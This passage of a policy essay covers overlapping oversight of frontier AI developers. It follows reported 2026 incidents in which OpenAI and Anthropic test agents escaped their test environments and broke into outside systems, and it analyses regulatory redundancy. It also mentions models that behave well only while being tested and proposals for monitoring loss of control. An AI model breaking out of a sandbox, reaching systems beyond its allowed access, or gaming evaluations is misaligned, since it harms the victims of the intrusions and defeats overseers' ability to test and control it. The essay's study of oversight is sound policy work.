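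The Commerce Department did not publicly repeat its June order against Anthropic's models, although that order concerned only a way around a safeguard and these agents had broken into real systems. Export controls would have been a poor remedy because they restrict who may use a model, and would not normally stop an American company from testing one on its own computers with American staff.

Members of Congress had less success. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing, partly because OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was happening. Mission Local reports that lawmakers' demands for OpenAI's records achieved little. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena on their own.

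A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that case "completely without merit".

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the tests involved and encrypted the prototype so that its researchers could no longer use it. Lindsay said the company had completely redesigned its testing environment and was restarting tests only once it was comfortable with the security. OpenAI accepted that this would slow its research. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also promises automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a more centralised response to incidents.

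Anthropic halted its tests, told the three organisations and brought in an outside group to review what had happened. By 10 August, Anthropic was running only tests without open internet access while it built better monitoring. Guru said the company still wanted some tests to use the internet eventually, because its models have internet access when customers use them.

Both companies described most of these steps at the August hearing, two weeks before the Commission's first requests and seven weeks before Bonta's subpoena, so those formal demands cannot have caused them. The companies may still have acted partly to avoid action by regulators, and OpenAI was already briefing its own safety committee regularly. The public has to rely mainly on the companies' claims that the changes work. The Commission could check those claims by testing the new safeguards or demanding evidence about them.

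In Australia, the main changes so far are in government. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected website. The taskforce is checking whether OpenAI broke Australian law, but government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC. The government planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Its priorities include making developers responsible for what their agents do and giving developers a stronger financial incentive to install safeguards.

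### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that escapes a test?

Reports differ on when the Commission began asking about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Euronews linked the Commission's earlier requests to the break-ins. Bloomberg dates the questions to October. Virkkunen, whose account is the most direct, said the first requests covered companies' general precautions and that specific questions about the incidents followed on 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe.

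The European Commission had not announced a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI by early December, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had used the word "investigation" in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

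Any case would have to overcome the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He argued that a model that escapes from a laboratory is still not on the market, because its developer has not offered it to anyone. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

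An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act does not apply during the test itself, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Another possible argument, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The company's breach would then be its poor preparation, regardless of what the agent did afterwards.

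The virus comparison explains why someone should be responsible for the damage, but not why this law should apply. Scannell's reading is more natural for a model that a company has never offered to customers. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released and which took part in the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to the unreleased prototype, so the company could say that its product played a minor part.

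The Commission could also argue that the exemption was never meant to cover everything before release, because companies must notify it of the most advanced models during development. The EU's code of practice commits both companies to reduce risks and report incidents, but the code is voluntary and cannot widen the scope of the law. The companies could also object that the known break-ins happened before the Commission's powers began on 2 August.

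If the Commission opens a case and a company challenges the result, the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. If the court ruled for the company, the Commission could not act on an accident in a test until the developer put the model on sale, even if the victims were European.

### Where the bodies overlapped and what they missed

The Commission, Bonta, the Iowa-led states, the FTC and members of Congress all questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic received far fewer questions, because California's lawsuit and the Iowa-led inquiry concern only OpenAI. Some of this repetition is useful, because Bonta needs evidence of misleading statements while the Commission needs to know which incidents affected Europe, and neither can rely on the other to ask its questions. But all of them need the same basic list of incidents, with dates, models and victims. Virkkunen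 pointed to the American investigations when she described her own in November, but she did not mention exchanging evidence with them.

Services Australia would not have learned sooner from any of these inquiries that an agent had been inside its portal. OpenAI had to find the breach in its own records, which the agency could not access, and then decide whom to tell. It told the agency a month after the California hearing at which legislators questioned the company about its agents.

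## Do overlapping bodies strengthen or weaken oversight?

When several bodies oversee the same developers, at least one is more likely to notice a dangerous model, as long as they don't all rely on the same tests or the same permission. Overlap does much less to get the danger fixed. If several bodies can warn a developer but none can compel it to act, giving one of them stronger powers usually helps more than adding another body.

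### Landau's case for duplication

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the belief that good administration has no duplication. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with an airliner that had rudder trouble, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they contain so many backups, and that backups could make government agencies reliable too.

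The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from undependable parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that his solution was to give the same data to several machines and accept the answer that most of them produced. If one part fails once in 10,000 uses and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail together once in 100 million. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's conclusion that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability".

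Duplication also helps organisations find their own mistakes. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the US defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect error. The post gives the example of the Pentagon, which was paying more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch and had no way to know that this was too much until SpaceX offered one for under $100 million.

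When oversight bodies overlap, one can catch what another misses. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) give the hypothetical example of a drilling regulator that neglects its safety standards and a Coast Guard inspection that finds the unsafe rig anyway. *Redundant Accountability* (2010), a study of autonomous government agencies, found that overlapping overseers were more likely to discover misconduct. They also reduced the agencies' information advantage over the ministers responsible for them, though the overlap had some drawbacks.

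### When the backup fails too

Von Neumann's calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer was identical and shut down for the same reason within milliseconds of the first, and the rocket broke up.

AI safety institutes could share a blind spot like this. If a model can recognise a standard test and behave well only while being tested, ten institutes that use the test will all get the same false reassurance. The institutes' international network is trying to make its members' methods compatible. This would make their results easier to compare but could spread one institute's mistake to the others.

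Downer also warns that a backup can fail unnoticed while nobody is using it. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a backup part could break without anyone knowing, after which one more failure could cause a disaster. Similarly, a regulator that has never used its legal power to demand access to a model may discover only in an emergency that it lacks the secure computers or specialist staff to use that access.

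More overseers can even make a system less safe. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made this argument about the extra guards that experts wanted at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identified three dangers:

- common-mode error, in which one cause disables every layer of protection;
- social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the others;
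- overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied to Sagan that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that Sagan had shown only that their number needs careful thought. Similarly, an AI developer could conceivably release a model sooner because it expects AISI to catch anything serious, but that possibility is a poor reason to abolish AISI.

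### Shirking, conflicting demands and blurred responsibility

Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", because agencies with the same task rarely duplicate each other exactly. For example, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law, but only the Justice Department pursues criminal cases. Such sharing is normal, and *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites research in which the average US law sampled gave powers to almost three executive agencies.

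Sharing a task makes it easier for an agency to neglect it, since the agency can blame another if something goes wrong. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that giving several agencies the same task most often leads them to abdicate it. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, reached a more qualified conclusion using a game-theoretic model in which agencies choose how hard to work. In the model, having several agencies helps a government most when none of them shares its goals. If even one agency largely shares those goals, the others add less, and the group may achieve less than one agency would alone.

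Ting's result suggests that a legislature worried about AI should first ask whether it already has one committed regulator. If it does, giving that regulator more money may help more than creating a rival. The case for assigning the work to more than one body is stronger if every existing body has some other priority, such as growth or good relations with developers.

Conflicting demands also take up companies' time. Fifteen US federal agencies have a part in food safety, and in 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found their oversight inconsistent and badly coordinated. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that Chinese contractors on public projects had higher compliance costs where official bodies overlapped more. Frontier developers can easily afford such costs. The more serious problem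 is that the few people at a company who understand an incident may spend weeks answering similar questions from different authorities, as OpenAI had to after its agents broke into outside systems.

Companies can also exploit overlap by taking their case to the friendliest official. During the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks repeatedly appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and these appeals appear to have undermined the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's efforts to deal with failing banks.

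The least visible problem is that there may be nobody responsible for the whole system. Rost describes how American states use different algorithms to assess the risk that offenders will commit another crime. Because the tools vary, no single bad one can damage sentencing nationwide. But no body monitors the tools across states, and the states do not share data on how well they perform.

Rost also uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which someone must be able to see what a company did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Overlapping bodies can divide these tasks so that none can hold the company to account. In Britain, AISI sees the models and parliamentary committees question the companies, but no body can penalise a developer for an unsafe release.

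### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Three bodies test a model with a dangerous flaw, and each has a 50 per cent chance of spotting it, independently of the others. All three rely on the developer's voluntary access, which holds 60 per cent of the time and which they gain or lose together. If any of them finds the flaw, the developer corrects it one time in five. The chance of correction is

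P = a × [1 − (1 − d)^n] × c,

where a is the chance of access, d each body's chance of spotting the flaw, n the number of bodies, and c the chance that a finding leads to correction.

With guaranteed access, all three bodies would miss the flaw 12.5 per cent of the time, so at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. Voluntary access cuts this to 52.5 per cent. Because only a fifth of findings lead to correction, the flaw would be corrected 10.5 per cent of the time.

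| Arrangement | Chance that the flaw is corrected |
|---|---|
| Three bodies, as described | 10.5% |
| A fourth body on the same terms | 11.25% |
| Any number of bodies on the same terms | Always below 12% |
| Three bodies with guaranteed access | 17.5% |
| Three bodies with twice the chance of correction | 21% |
| Three bodies with both improvements | 35% |

Oversight fails if any one of access, detection or correction fails. Acquisition Talk illustrates how quickly such failures add up with a 100-step process that succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time, even though each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Of the three oversight steps in this example, an extra body improves detection, which is already the strongest.

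The result depends mainly on the low assumed chance of correction, which may be too pessimistic for some developers. OpenAI, for instance, responded to AISI's vulnerability reports with engineering fixes. If developers corrected 80 per cent of the flaws that testers found, the three bodies would achieve 42 per cent. Voluntary access would then be the main weakness, because guaranteeing access would raise the total to 70 per cent, while raising correction to 100 per cent would raise it only to 52.5 per cent.

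The assumption that all three bodies lose access together is also too simple. In autumn 2026, British testers lost access to an Anthropic model while the US government could still review new models first. If the developer decided separately on each body's access, with the same 60 per cent chance of granting it, the original 10.5 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent.

A fourth body would help much more in three situations:

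- The first three are poor at finding flaws. If each spotted only 10 per cent of them, a fourth would improve the result by 27 per cent instead of 7 per cent, though from a very low base.
- The first three use the same test, so they all succeed or all fail. They would then do no better than a single body, at 6 per cent, and a fourth with a different test would raise this to 9 per cent.
- The fourth has a legal right of access. It could then test the model even when the developer shut out the others, and the total would reach 15.25 per cent.

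More bodies also produce more false alarms. If each independently flagged a safe model 10 per cent of the time, three bodies would raise at least one false alarm about 27 per cent of the time, and four about 34 per cent of the time. A developer that received many false warnings would have more reason to ignore the true ones. But it might take a warning more seriously if several bodies had issued it separately.

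The benefit of another body also depends on who has to agree. In the example, one finding is enough for the developer to act. If all three bodies had to agree, the result would fall from 10.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and a fourth body would halve that figure. Requiring agreement before officials can stop a model weakens oversight as the number of bodies grows. Oversight becomes stronger with each added body if all of them must approve a release, but more models that are safe are also delayed. In June 2026 one US department could take Fable 5 offline, but several had to approve its return.

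### The form of oversight without its substance

Organisations have reasons to create oversight bodies even when the bodies change nothing. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt the structures society expects of them because these bring legitimacy and resources. If a structure would interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids close inspection, a practice Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling".

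Governments face similar pressure. Sagan notes that after a disaster, leaders have to show that they are doing something, even if they are unsure what caused it. Creating an institute or task force meets that need quickly. The new body can still do useful work later, but its founding is not evidence that it will.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how symbolic structures can also weaken legislation. American civil-rights law prohibited employers from discriminating but left unclear what they had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and complaints procedures, which signalled good faith and left managers much of their discretion. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what counted as compliance.

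AI law is open to the same problem because it relies heavily on documents that developers write. An understaffed regulator can easily check that a company has a safety framework and a committee, but will find it much harder to check whether the committee hears bad news in time or whether managers change their plans when it objects. If regulators check only that the framework and committee exist, developers will have little reason to do more.

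Edelman's work is consistent with some of these structures being effective. People hired to run a compliance office may come to believe in its purpose and push for real changes. OpenAI's safety committee, which the company itself created, has obtained two delays, according to its chair's testimony. The best way to tell whether a body is effective is to look for cases in which it disagreed with its company or government and prevailed.

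### How dependence can lead to capture

An overseer can come to serve its industry without being bribed. A testing institute that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer. Its staff may have worked at the companies it tests or hope to work there, and may share their colleagues' view of which risks are serious.

No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding to protect its access. But outsiders would struggle to notice if it had, because the institute publishes mostly aggregated results.

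In theory, overlap protects against capture because an industry has to win over several agencies instead of one. Freeman and Rossi add that an agency better able to resist pressure can sometimes make up for a weaker one. But they note that when every agency can veto a decision, capturing one may be enough to block it.

This protection is weaker for frontier AI because many bodies depend on the same few companies for access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to the British and American testers, and both companies have given METR access for its reviews. A developer doesn't need to lobby each of these bodies if all of them fear losing access.

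One solution is to collect evidence that developers do not control. *Signals in the Noise* proposes an international monitoring body that would look for AI systems operating outside human control. It would use three main sources:

- conversations that users publish, which may show a model deceiving people or defying instructions;
- public internet records, which may reveal that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself;
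- comparisons between what a model tells its operators and what it does.

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, already uses the first method and has documented hundreds of incidents. The report acknowledges that public evidence alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, since companies hold many of the most useful records. Models that people run on their own computers are also harder to monitor. Still, a body with its own evidence could keep working if a developer withdrew its cooperation. According to the report, the most important step is steady funding from outside the industry.

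### Can voluntary practice harden into law?

Defenders of voluntary oversight argue that it makes binding rules easier to write and pass. Companies try out a practice, others copy it, and legislators then require what most of the industry already does. By then people know what works, and most companies have little to change.

California's SB 53 partly supports this view. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, companies made voluntary commitments at the international summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025 California required large developers by law to publish and follow such a framework.

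But SB 53 requires only part of what developers were already doing. Some gave outside testers early access to their models, which the law doesn't require.

In the EU, Parliament and the member states adopted the AI Act before experts finished the voluntary code of practice. The code turned some of the developers' existing methods into a common standard, but the binding duties come from the Act. This suggests that a voluntary code can make a law workable, but it is weaker evidence that voluntary practice leads to law.

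It is also a clearer test of Edelman's concern. The Commission promises to place more trust in companies that sign the code. The code will help the Commission decide what to look for if it still examines their models, but will have become the kind of symbol Edelman described if the Commission treats a signature as sufficient evidence.

Companies can also weaken their voluntary practices before legislators act. Anthropic, for example, removed earlier commitments to pause from its safety policy. If a legislature waits for companies to settle on a standard, that standard may be lower than their earlier practices.

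### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Who gathers the evidence | Who can act on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | The agency | The agency | Nobody can step in if it fails |
| A lead agency | Several bodies, which advise the lead | The lead agency | Other bodies may leave the work to it |
| Licensed private auditors | The auditors | A regulator, if the law allows it | Auditors may depend on their clients |
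| Shared evidence with separate powers | Several bodies, which pool it | Each body under its own law | One error or leak can affect all of them |

A single agency would make it clear whom to blame, but Freeman and Rossi are sceptical of mergers because legislators and interest groups defend existing agencies, and a merger may only move the conflicts inside one organisation. The Department of Homeland Security combined more than forty agencies after 2001, yet disputes over who should investigate drug trafficking continued. Federal auditors warned that these disputes could endanger officers. A merger of AI oversight bodies could at most unite those of one government, so developers would still answer to several other governments.

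Some oversight functions are also worth keeping separate. In American workplace safety, one agency writes and enforces the rules, and an independent commission hears employers' challenges. This protects employers by keeping the agency from judging its own cases.

A lead agency coordinates the others without absorbing them. In 2010, nine US agencies that had to approve power lines on federal land agreed on a single lead agency and a shared environmental record. Previously, they had dealt with applications one after another.

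The law can also require a lead agency to consult specialists. Under the US Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult wildlife officials before major projects. The officials' opinion is formally advisory, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court. A similar rule requiring the Commerce Department to consult CAISSI would be milder than the Atlantic Council's proposal, because the department could still restrict a model against CAISSI's advice if it explained why.

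Licensed private auditors would add skilled testers faster than most governments can hire them. If the law required audits, developers could no longer refuse access. But an auditor has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry. Auditors would also need to report serious flaws directly to a body with the power to act, or developers could ignore the flaws.

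Pooling evidence is the most promising remedy because it keeps the advantages of overlap and reduces its drawbacks. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that overlap and coordination are separate choices, so agencies can keep overlapping powers and still coordinate.

The US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulated fuel economy, wrote joint rules for cars. They formed joint technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's methods, but each kept its own model and legal authority.

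AI regulators could share a record of incidents, including the logs, and still reach separate decisions under their own laws. They should share the raw evidence but analyse it separately, so that they don't repeat one another's errors.

Such agreements need to be at least partly public. Freeman and Rossi found that American agencies often leave their interagency agreements unpublished, and that courts do not review many of them. Security concerns and trade secrets would limit what governments could exchange, especially across the Atlantic. California and New York would be a sensible place to start, because their laws cover nearly the same companies and require similar reports. They would probably need a confidentiality agreement first.
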